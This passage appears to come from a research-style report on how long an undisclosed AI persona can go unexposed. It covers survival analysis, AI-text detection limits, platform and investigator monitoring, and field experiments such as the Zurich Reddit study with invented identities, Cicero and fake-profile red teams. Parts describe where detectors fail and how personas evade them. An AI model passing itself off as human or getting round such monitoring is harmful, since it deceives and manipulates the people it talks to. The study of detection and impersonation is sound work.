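If people had usable cues and lacked only a reason to look, group B should pick out the AI nearly as well as group C. If accuracy depends mainly on knowing the outcome, B should become equally more suspicious of both partners, and accuracy should rise only in C. If the hint mattered, D should be more accurate than C. Group E would show how often people suspect humans when someone merely raises the possibility. Group F would show how easily people find signs of a machine when there was none. If people in F are as confident as those in C and list as many signs, remembered signs are weak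 evidence.

Measuring hindsight bias requires a record from before the reveal. Half of each group could answer a few questions every evening, including one on how natural each partner seemed, and try to recall their answers after the reveal. Remembering more doubt than they had recorded would show hindsight bias, though there could also have been real cues. The other half would skip the evening questions, because answering them might create suspicion.

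About 43 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 90% correct. With six groups, roughly 260 people would have to complete the study, about 12 times as many as in the original study. Group F would need especially careful ethical review because its members would hear a second lie before learning the truth.

### How far the result reaches

Several features of the study made it easier for the AI to pass as human. Partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a university was in effect vouching for them. The rules prohibited calls, pictures, links and moving to another platform, which ruled out many ways a suspicious person might check. Participants also couldn't discuss their experience until the study ended, so they couldn't show the chats to a sceptical friend. None of these restrictions would apply to Walt and Denise on Joanne's forum.

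The daily minimum of 15 minutes kept people talking to a partner they might otherwise have dropped. The researchers acknowledge that it hides how many would have lost interest in the first few days, when real scammers lose many of their targets. The study can therefore show how much trust forms when contact continues, but not how often people would stay in contact without the requirement.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. The researchers attributed this to a lack of time or interest, not to any harm, but the partners could have contributed to the loss of interest. Every participant had both an AI and a human partner, so withdrawals would bias the comparison only if the people who left felt differently about the two. If all ten had refused both requests to install an app, the success rates would have been about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human.

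The human partners are probably the weakest part of the comparison. Six hours of training doesn't make someone a skilled manipulator, and the researchers expect experienced scammers to do better. If the same few employees were each paired with several participants, one dull employee would have lowered several scores, and the p-values don't account for that. The study gives good reason to think that an AI can win more trust than a briefly trained employee, but not that it can win more than a professional.

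Other limits suggest that the study may understate the risk. The models are old, and the researchers argue that university participants know more about technology than many scam victims do. A real operation also may not need the AI to last for months. Scam workers interviewed for the same paper described handing victims over to senior staff after winning their trust.

But a week is very short for a persona that has to last. The study provides only 22 relationship-weeks with an AI partner, all of them first weeks, which is too few to set more than a loose limit on the hazard. It also didn't test whether a participant would still believe in the partner after a missed birthday, a cancelled visit or a second request for a favour.

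No independent team appears to have repeated the week-long experiment. According to Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, the study's published materials let others reproduce only a separate test of content filters. In that test, three commercial filters failed to recognise any of 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues as scams, and the few messages they flagged were harmless. The researchers withheld the agent's code to prevent misuse, though verified researchers can ask for access. A replication with a current model would be more useful than an exact copy, especially if it swapped the apps, used experienced human partners and asked about suspicion before mentioning AI.

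## How suspicion and evidence build up over time

A pass rate describes one moment, but over three months, the time at which someone discovers that the persona is an AI matters more. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study deaths after surgery and machine failures, treats this discovery as a dated event that occurs during the test in some relationships but not in others.

### Hazard and survival

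A tester estimates the hazard for each week from the relationships that have lasted until then. If 50 relationships reach week 5 and one ends in exposure during it, the estimated hazard for week 5 is 2%. The survival curve shows the share of relationships still unexposed after each week. It comes from multiplying the weekly chances of getting through:

share unexposed after n weeks = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

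Here h₁ is the hazard in week 1, h₂ in week 2, and so on. With a constant hazard of 2% a week, 78% of relationships remain unexposed after 12 weeks and 59% after 26. The median time to exposure is about 34 weeks.

Most tests will stop long before that. A relationship that is still going when the test ends is "censored", which means the tester knows only that exposure would have come later, if at all. Leaving out censored relationships underrates the persona, and counting them as permanent successes overrates it. The survival curve avoids both errors by counting each relationship only in the weeks when testers observed it.

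The same rule applies to contacts who leave. If Denise gives up sewing and leaves the forum on day 50, her relationship with Joanne counts for seven weeks and then drops out of the calculation. This works only if her departure is unrelated to suspicion. If she decided that Joanne was a bot and quietly stopped replying, that was an exposure, and a tester who records it as an ordinary departure will underestimate the hazard. Testers therefore need to ask people who go silent why they stopped replying.

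### How little one week settles

Some participants in the seven-day study of hidden AI partners had doubts, but the results below assume that none of its 22 relationships ended the week in exposure. If the weekly hazard, meaning the chance that a relationship is exposed in a given week, is h, then the chance that all 22 go unexposed is (1 − h)²². This falls to 5% when h is 12.7%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any weekly hazard from zero to 12.7%. At a constant hazard of 12.7%, only about 20% of relationships would remain unexposed after 12 weeks, while at a hazard near zero almost all would. If one of the 22 had been exposed, the upper limit would have been about 20% a week, at which about 7% would remain unexposed after 12 weeks.

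Recruiting more people to observe a thousand relationships in week 1, with no exposures, would lower the upper limit for that week to 0.3% but provide no information about week 9. Observing twelve people for one week each can replace observing one person for twelve weeks only if the hazard stays constant.

### Why the hazard may fall or jump

The hazard probably changes over time, and it might fall as trust grows for two reasons. Walt may excuse more of Joanne's slips as he grows fond of her. Checking also becomes more awkward, because asking a friend of two months whether she is real is close to an insult. No controlled study has run long enough to measure this.

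The average hazard can also fall without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose half of Joanne's contacts are wary, with a hazard of 5% a week, and half are easygoing, with a hazard of 0.5%. The average starts at 2.75%. Wary contacts tend to expose her sooner and leave the group, so the average among those who remain falls to 2.1% in week 13 and 1.5% in week 27. A tester who mistook this for growing trust would underestimate the risk of exposure when Joanne meets new people, half of whom would again be wary.

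Some events raise the hazard suddenly. Suppose it is 2% every week except week 9, when contacts ask for a video call and 30% of them conclude from the response that Joanne is an AI.

| Pattern of hazard | Unexposed after 8 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 85% | 78% | 59% |
| Half wary, half easygoing | 81% | 74% | 57% |
| 2%, with a video-call request in week 9 | 85% | 56% | 42% |

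An eight-week test could not distinguish a constant hazard from one that jumps soon after the test ends. The seven-day study banned calls, so it can't be used to estimate the size of such a jump.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on AI-text detection, explains why requests like this are so informative. A questioner can pick questions that a person and a machine would answer differently, while a reader has only the finished text. The best test that chooses each question based on earlier answers is always at least as informative as the best fixed list, and it can be much more informative. A video call is an extreme case, since most people can join one and a text-only system cannot.

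### Every message adds evidence

Walt's trust may stop him from looking for signs of a machine, but the messages that might contain them keep piling up on his phone. The standard measure of the evidence in a message is the log-likelihood ratio. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that an AI system would write that message divided by the probability that a person would. A positive value favours an AI, a negative one favours a person, and the unit is the nat. If the messages are independent, their values add:

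log odds of an AI = log prior odds + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

The prior odds are the odds someone would give before reading anything, and each s is the value for one message.

Suppose Joanne's messages each provide only 0.02 nats of evidence on average, about what a detector provides if it classifies 55% of single messages correctly. After 50 messages the total is 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After 500 it is 10 nats, which multiplies them by about 22,000.

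| Chance of an AI before reading | After 50 messages | After 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% |

The prior matters a great deal at 50 messages and much less later. A prior a hundred times lower delays an ideal detector by only about 230 messages, which is less than 12 days at the 20 messages a day Joanne sends Walt.

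These figures describe the average case, and actual messages vary. In a simple bell-curve approximation, the total would still point towards a human about 24% of the time after 50 messages and about 1% of the time after 500.

One event can also outweigh days of chat. If 30% of real forum members would decline a video call and a text-only system always declines, one refusal multiplies the odds that the member is an AI by 3.3, as much as 60 ordinary messages. A second refusal adds less, because a shy person who declined once will probably decline again.

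### The argument that a long impersonation must fail

This arithmetic suggests that exposure is only a matter of time. The argument has three premises:

1. AI messages differ statistically from human ones, however slightly.
2. The differences add up, so enough messages will separate an AI from a person.
3. Someone will put the messages together and act on the result.

A theorem by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, connects the size of the difference to the number of texts needed. They measure the difference by total variation, δ, which is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. They measure detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI sample a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. When δ is 0.1, even a perfect detector can't get above an AUC of about 0.6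 with a single text, barely better than guessing. With independent texts, the number needed to reach an AUC of ε grows in proportion to:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of messages needed, but some number is always enough unless the difference is zero. The formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give an actual message count. A second version of the theorem covers texts that depend on each other, such as several on the same topic, and requires more of them.

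### Do the texts differ?

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on writing one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tuned the models' output to seem more human, classifiers identified the AI replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Emotional tone was a persistent clue. A detector that is right 75% of the time provides about 0.55 nats of evidence per reply, over 25 times the figure assumed for Joanne. But eight of the nine models were small, and the classifiers were trained on text from the same models.

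Longer texts by current models are also detectable. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models with no special training or tools to judge whether documents were AI-written. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. The documents were mostly essays, news, fiction and reviews, with an average length of 751 words, so the result doesn't directly apply to a two-line message.

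The strongest evidence that detection is hard comes from *When Detection Fails* by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025). They created 505,159 AI-written social media posts and found that detectors worked when the defender had access to the model, as research usually assumes. Detectability dropped dramatically when they assumed instead that an attacker had fine-tuned a model and kept it private.

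This doesn't show that the private model wrote exactly like a person. The calculation for Joanne assumes a detector that knows the true probabilities, while a real detector has to estimate them from examples and can miss a difference absent from those examples. The premise that texts differ is therefore well supported, but in practice only the part of the difference that a detector can use matters. If the usable δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of messages needed rises a hundredfold. At Joanne's pace, detection would then take almost two years instead of a week.

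### Do the differences keep adding up?

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on text from two models imitating real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested them on AI-run Twitter accounts that had played no part in the training. For one detector, the AUC was 0.72 on single messages, about 0.97 with 20 messages per account, and 0.989 with all of an account's messages. Pooling an account's messages clearly works, although these bots were easy targets because they were older and other researchers had first identified them when they gave themselves away. In a separate comparison, text from the larger of the two models was harder to detect.

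The gain was smaller than the simple sum predicts. If the messages had been independent, 20 should have brought the AUC above 0.99. By a rough bell-curve calculation, 20 messages provided about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and an account's whole history only as much as about 15. An account repeats its habits, so much of the evidence in the hundredth message was already in the first twenty.

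A deeper reason evidence levels off is that, as Schnell points out, human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild, a lawyer and someone writing in a second language all write differently. A detector therefore has to determine whether some real person might write the way Joanne does, which is harder than showing that she differs from the average forum member. Once a hundred messages have established that she writes in a tidy, friendly style and favors complete sentences, another hundred like them do little to rule out a human who writes that way. Schnell also notes that extra text can't make the best classifier worse, but without further assumptions its error doesn't necessarily shrink to zero.

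Some differences between AI and human writing survive a deliberate disguise. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) studied AI text that imitated individual human styles well enough to get past every detector they tried when each document was judged alone. As they pooled more documents from the same source, the AI and human texts became distinguishable again. They therefore recommend judging an account by many samples, which should also reduce false accusations.

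Pooling evidence across messages averages out a detector's random errors, but its systematic errors accumulate. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic English by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. The share of human texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors, and the same edits raised some detectors' AI scores while lowering others'. If a faulty detector adds 0.02 nats of evidence for an AI each time a real member writes a message in careful second-language English, then after 500 messages its estimated odds that she is an AI will be about 22,000 times higher than at the start.

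The rule for raising an alarm also affects how often people are falsely accused. Suppose a monitor accuses an account as soon as any single message looks like AI, using a detector that correctly classifies 99% of human messages. Chen and Wang (2024) show in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that the chance of falsely accusing a person reaches 99.3% after 500 messages.

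Their alternative imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, message by message, that the unknown writer's detector scores differ on average from those of a pool of human texts. If they don't differ, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A monitor that raises an alarm only at $20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long it runs. If the writer is an AI, a larger gap between the average scores shortens the expected wait. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) reduced the wait with better betting strategies, even when human and AI scores overlapped substantially.

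When the monitor watches one account, the 5% guarantee covers a writer whose average score equals the pool's, but individual people's averages differ. Given enough messages, the test will flag a real member as an AI because her average differs from the pool's. A monitor for forum accounts would have to allow for the whole range of human averages, and an AI whose average lies inside that range could then stay undetected indefinitely. Evidence from these differences therefore accumulates, but probably only up to a limit that depends on how unusual the persona's writing is among people.

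### An ordinary contact

Evidence, even if conclusive, exposes a persona only when someone examines it. Contacts know the persona best and can ask it anything, but most see only their own chat and have no reason to analyse it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists features that software can easily measure in a text, such as how much sentence length varies and how often the writer says "I" or "me". Both tend to be lower in AI writing. Walt reads one message at a time, so he won't notice that the persona says "I" a few per cent less often than a person would.

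In the seven-day study, 20 of the 22 participants identified the AI, but only after learning that there was one. The chance that someone like Walt detects an AI at any given time probably depends less on the number of messages than on events that make him reconsider the old ones, such as a contradiction, a request for money or a sceptical remark from Carol. The assumption that someone will piece the messages together is therefore weak for ordinary contacts, and a persona could go unexposed for months even though the chat history contains evidence against it.

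### A platform

A platform has data that an individual contact lacks. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that sites such as Reddit and Amazon already keep users' full posting histories, so pooling a user's posts requires no new data collection. Platforms can also compare accounts and analyse when they post. But they usually can't read end-to-end encrypted private messages, which may carry most of the communication in a close relationship.

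Timing and duplication reveal crude automation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a search for coordinated fake accounts among 174,458 accounts on a platform for AI agents. The researchers looked for four signs:

- an unusually large number of posts
- three or more posts in a row less than a second apart
- near-identical text
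- more than ten accounts posting in the same thread within five seconds

The method flagged 66% of the accounts, and in a manual check of 200 of these, 94% were flagged correctly. Nearly all the flags came from rapid bursts and duplicated text, while only 27 accounts were flagged for synchronised posting. The check covered only flagged accounts, so it doesn't show how many the method missed. The agent in the seven-day study delayed its replies and went offline at night, and would probably have shown none of the four signs.

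Network analysis looks for accounts that follow, share or reply to each other in unnatural patterns. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that operators adapt to such methods and that studies of whole campaigns often come after the fact. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes a simulated group of AI accounts whose connections closely resembled those of human networks. A single persona like Joanne is even harder to detect this way because she isn't part of a group of fake accounts. She joins one forum and talks to its members, as a real newcomer would.

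Platforms also have to be cautious because they check so many accounts. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 texts come from an AI, it flags 95 of them along with 495 human texts, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If 1% of 10,000 accounts were run by AI, a detector with the rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about one. But the model also flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. If they were all human and the same rate held for forum accounts, there would be about 50 false flags for every 97 correct ones, too many for automatic bans.

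A platform may also care little whether Joanne is an AI as long as she causes no trouble. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), social media platforms mostly apply their existing rules to AI content, which prohibit, for example, scams, spam and impersonation. The platforms say they look for violations with the same methods they use for other posts. A platform's hazard for a quiet persona may therefore stay low until somebody reports her.

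### A determined investigator

A journalist, a fraud examiner or a suspicious relative of Carol's starts with a higher prior than a platform does, because something has already drawn their attention to one account. They can spend hours investigating Joanne by collecting her public posts, asking her contacts for their chats, searching for her supposed employer and requesting a call. The tools for checking text have also become cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

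Some models can often identify the source of a text as well as whether AI wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though it rarely named the exact model. Given a single comment from a human Reddit user, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind it 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for people with more than 500 posts in the past year. This could expose an AI that takes over or copies a well-known account, if the model no longer attributes the comments to the original writer. It is much less useful for an invented person like Joanne. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't know, so failing to recognise Joanne would only show that she isn't a prolific writer, and most bookkeepers aren't.

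Investigators can also try to link accounts to each other. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split each of thousands of Reddit users' comment histories into two profiles a year apart and had language models match them. Among 10,000 candidates, the system correctly matched about a third of users, with 99% of its guesses correct. More material made matching much easier. In another test, which used film discussions, the system correctly matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its guesses correct.

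Their system relied mainly on what people said about themselves and their interests, and less on style. That limits its use against an operator with several personas, because Joanne and a retired pilot run by the same system would have different jobs, towns and hobbies. Style is what they would be most likely to share, and the work of Rivera Soto and colleagues suggests that pooled samples could reveal it. But two accounts that share a chatbot's style may belong to real people who polish their posts with the same AI tool. Content becomes useful again if an operator replaces an exposed Joanne with a new woman who also restores sewing machines in Ohio and tells the same stories.

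An investigator comes closest to satisfying all three premises because they have full access to the messages, time to ask questions and a reason to suspect the account. The hazard then depends mainly on how often anyone investigates, which varies with what the persona does. A persona that asks people for money is likely to attract an investigator sooner than one that explains how to clear a jammed bobbin.

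The consequences of an exposure also depend on who makes it. If Walt finds Joanne out and tells nobody, only that relationship ends, but if the platform removes her account, all twelve of her relationships end on the same day. A tester who counted those as twelve independent exposures would badly misjudge the hazard. The record of a long test should therefore show who made each exposure, what prompted it, and the date.

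## Field experiments and red-team exercises with undisclosed accounts

A few teams have placed undisclosed accounts among people who weren't expecting an experiment. The longest and most disputed case involving AI took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there, many under invented identities. The experiment lasted four months, about 17 times as long as the seven-day study of hidden AI partners, but the accounts spent almost none of that time in a continuing relationship with anyone.

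### The Zurich experiment

The team's anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure. A model screened new posts and kept those that could be answered without knowledge of recent events. The software then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

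The researchers measured success in deltas, the symbols that a post's author awards to a comment that changed their view.

| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to go on | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post, plus guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
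| AI, community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2% to 3% |

A model made the guesses from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The guesses seem to have added little, since the personalised and generic conditions had nearly the same results.

The accounts answered 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted and analysed only 478. This could have inflated the rates if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts. With three groups of equal size, the published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 comments. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be nearly 7%, still above the human figure. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*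 gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The abstract describes the experiment as still running, so later comments may explain the higher totals.

The human average is also easy to beat. It includes all direct replies to posts, even hasty ones, while each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. The AI could also invent a relevant life story whenever one would help.

These percentages measure persuasion, not whether readers believed in a persona, because someone can award a delta to a good argument without thinking about who wrote it.

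A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. The team told the moderators that it had written none of the comments itself, but reviewers could still have helped the impersonation by holding back replies that would give the account away. The abstract doesn't include the number of comments they rejected. Without this review, the system might have had worse results, or the same ones if the reviewers approved nearly everything.

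### "Never raised concerns"

The researchers write in their abstract that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They take this as a hint that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities. They don't explain how they checked, and suspicious users might, for several reasons, have left no trace that the researchers could see.

The forum's own rules may have discouraged members from publicly accusing accounts of being AI. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they explained that members could discuss the fake AI accounts named in that post without breaking Rule 3. This suggests that calling another member a bot would normally risk breaking the rule, so a cautious member would have kept quiet or written to the moderators privately. The researchers couldn't have read those private messages, and they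 might have missed a public accusation that a moderator quickly removed.

Most readers also had little reason to pursue a suspicion, since they saw one comment from a stranger and moved on. *RealityTest* found that most people don't ask directly even when they want to find out. The Decoder's summary that participants "reportedly did not notice" the AI goes further than the evidence, because people can notice something and not mention it.

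Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*, point out that the study had no controls for bots, so some of the persuaded "users" could themselves have been language models. Such accounts would be unlikely to complain about another bot.

The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and wrote that Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service. Alpert and Adams put the total at 34, of which Reddit removed 21. A Reddit spokesperson said the platform had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But the company's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said Reddit hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can recognise a fake account without knowing who runs it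 or why.

So even if no user ever complained, Reddit removed about 62% of the accounts. If all 34 had started on the first day and run for 17 weeks, that loss would correspond to a constant hazard of about 5.5% a week. The true figure would be higher if many accounts started later, and lower if Reddit removed some of them after the commenting had stopped. Removal is also not strictly the same as exposure, since Reddit hasn't published what gave each account away, and its systems may have reacted to how the accounts were created or behaved instead of to the writing. The operator loses the account either way, but the cause matters to a tester because an operator could fix a suspicious sign-up pattern without improving the model.

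The removal dates would be more useful than the total. With each account's start and end dates, anyone could draw a survival curve for undisclosed AI accounts on a large platform. This would be the first real data on the account-level hazard over several months.

### Four months of separate comments

After the disclosure, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the accounts' comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussion threads. The accounts averaged about 46 comments each, but at most 17 can have been second or later comments in the same thread.

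A long impersonation depends on what happens after the first message, but the Zurich accounts rarely had to answer people who replied to them. Unlike Joanne, they did not need to remember a person, explain a contradiction, react to news or turn down a video call. The experiment was much closer to 1,500 very short tests with different judges than to one four-month test.

Each account kept a public comment history under a single name. The published procedure did not include a step for giving the model the account's earlier comments. The model wrote each reply from the post and, in the personalised condition, from guesses about the post's author. An account could therefore have claimed to be a veteran in one thread and a lifelong pacifist in another.

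The accounts had many opportunities for such contradictions, since Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person identity claims in 657 comments (43%), or about 20 per account. The model they used to code the comments read each one separately, so the results don't show whether an account's claims were consistent. The archive is public, so researchers could measure consistency with the contradiction score used for Joanne, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed any contradictions.

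The identities were often intimate. The moderators' examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder also lists a former surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans. These roles are harder to sustain than to play once, because an account that posed as a counsellor on a forum every week would eventually meet a real one.

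Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the comments read differently from human ones on the same forum. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction, both well above the levels in earlier studies of human comments. The disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. Length may be a better clue, since half the comments had between 200 and 256 words, a narrow range for 33 supposedly different people. A platform can notice this pattern by comparing accounts, although it isn't visible to a reader who sees only one comment.

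### The dispute over consent

Nobody who received these comments had agreed to take part in a study. After finishing the experiment, the researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025 and asked to inform the members. The moderators first complained to the university and waited for its answer, so members learned of the experiment only on 26 April.

The researchers argued that telling people would have made the study impossible. Testing persuasion in realistic scenarios required "an unaware setting", they wrote in a comment quoted in The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), because people who encounter a real manipulator get no warning. They considered the forum a relatively ethical place for the study, since its members ask for arguments against their own views. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but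 argued that the question was important enough to justify doing so. They also cited their review of every comment as a protection against harm.

The moderators answered that rejecting undisclosed AI is a core value of the forum and that they would have refused permission if asked. They objected especially to the profiling of members and the invented victims. They said the team had switched from the "values based" arguments in its original application to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. They also saw no need for deception, because OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first but could not accept anyone manipulating its members.

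Reddit sided with the moderators. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Lee called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. According to the same article, the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had consented and donated their data. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the team was open about everything except the one fact it had to hide from members.

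Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university issued the principal investigator a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and the insights important. It told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate and that the committee could not prevent it. It also promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

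Many outside researchers were harsher. The Atlantic took its headline from a criticism by Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for over two decades. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, worried about the forum, which can't work if members doubt that they are talking to people. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), rejects the idea that low risk removes the duty to inform. She argues that taking part in a study is a service, so people are entitled to know about even small risks. One of the researchers who ran the experiment wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

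Much of the disagreement is about whether a study can be valuable enough to justify deceiving people who never agreed to be studied. The Reddit members had none of the protections given to participants in the seven-day study, who were deceived about their partners but had volunteered for research, could leave, and learned the truth immediately afterwards.

The researchers' argument about awareness is sound for studying detection, since nobody can measure how long a hidden account goes unnoticed after announcing it. But the Zurich team mainly measured persuasion, and the moderators' alternative of testing arguments on a copy of the forum would have answered much of that question. The team reported only one sentence on detection, the question that best justifies deception, and it was about users not complaining.

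At first the researchers refused to give up publication. After the public reaction they apologised to the members, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university said this was their own decision. As a result, outsiders will probably never be able to check the persuasion rates properly. The moderators had opposed publication because they feared it would encourage more experiments of the same kind. Jaidka and Ahmed argue instead that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk. Their study used only the text of the released comments, so it required no further contact with the people deceived.

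### Cicero and the closed network

Meta's Cicero, an earlier AI system, did have to converse with people who took it for a human. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and often betray each other. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in an online league from 19 August to 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

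No in-game message showed that a player thought Cicero was an AI. After one game, a player said in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread. This record is more informative than Zurich's because the players had a strong reason to examine every message, although they were looking for lies about troop movements rather than signs of a machine.

Cicero played over eight weeks, but its contact with each opponent was much briefer. The 40 games had 240 human seats in total, and the average opponent met Cicero about three times. Because the games were anonymous, each gave Cicero a fresh start, and it was difficult to connect an ally in one game with a rival in the next. Negotiation rounds lasted five minutes, and all the games together took about 72 hours. Players also talked almost entirely about the board, so Cicero didn't need to invent a personal history,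 such as a childhood, a job or a sister.

Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner of the University of Notre Dame tested more ordinary conversation in *LLMs Among Us* (2024). They set up a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, and mixed AI accounts with 36 human participants. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 each played the same ten personas. The experiment had three four-day rounds, and after each round the participants labelled the accounts they had met as human or AI. They were right only 42% of the time, although they knew from the start that some accounts were bots. The choice of model made little difference, but some personas were much more convincing than others.

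Everyone on a closed network has agreed to be there, which solves the consent problem, and researchers can record every post. But a closed network also removes an impersonator's main protection, an unsuspecting audience, which makes the participants' poor accuracy notable. Four days is too short for the participants to get to know anyone, however, and these models are several generations old.

No AI laboratory or government institute appears to have published a 2026 exercise in which an AI account interacted for weeks with the same people, who had not been told it was an AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* is the closest in subject, but it tested models' answers in single sessions.

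### A month with a person behind the profile

People have run longer exercises without AI, and these provide a baseline for measuring any uplift an AI system gives an operator. In December 2009, the security consultant Thomas Ryan created Robin Sage, a fictional, attractive 25-year-old cyber threat analyst for the US Navy (*Getting in Bed with Robin Sage*, 2010). Over 28 days she gained about 300 connections on Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter, many of them in the military, intelligence agencies and security companies. Some contacts shared sensitive information, and others offered her work or invited her to dinner.

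Her profile was not put together very carefully. It gave her ten years of experience at the age of 25, and she had the same name as a well-known US Army exercise. Some people realized she was fake by the second day, after trying her phone number, looking for her among the graduates of the university she claimed to have attended, or noticing that her career was impossible. But there was no central place to report her, and new people kept accepting her requests for weeks.

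The result depends on whether testers count exposures by relationship or by account. Robin Sage failed with a contact within two days, but the account lasted the whole month because the contacts who knew she was fake didn't reach those who didn't. On Joanne's forum, all twelve members read the same threads, so one sceptic could do far more to expose the impersonation.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, ran an authorised red-team test on soldiers during a military exercise in an allied country. The findings appeared in 2019 in *The Current Digital Arena and its Risks to Serving Military Personnel*. Over about four weeks, the team set up fake Facebook pages, closed groups and profiles, and used advertisements to draw soldiers in. It then asked them about their units and sent them friend requests. For around $60, the team identified about 150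 soldiers, located several battalions, tracked troop movements and persuaded some soldiers to leave their posts against orders.

A plausible group and a few well-chosen questions were enough; the soldiers did not need to believe in any one persona for long or feel close to it. A test that measures only how long a persona lasts could therefore miss serious harm in the first week.

### The exercises compared

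| Exercise | Duration | Contact with the same people | Human help | Was the audience warned? | What counted as exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
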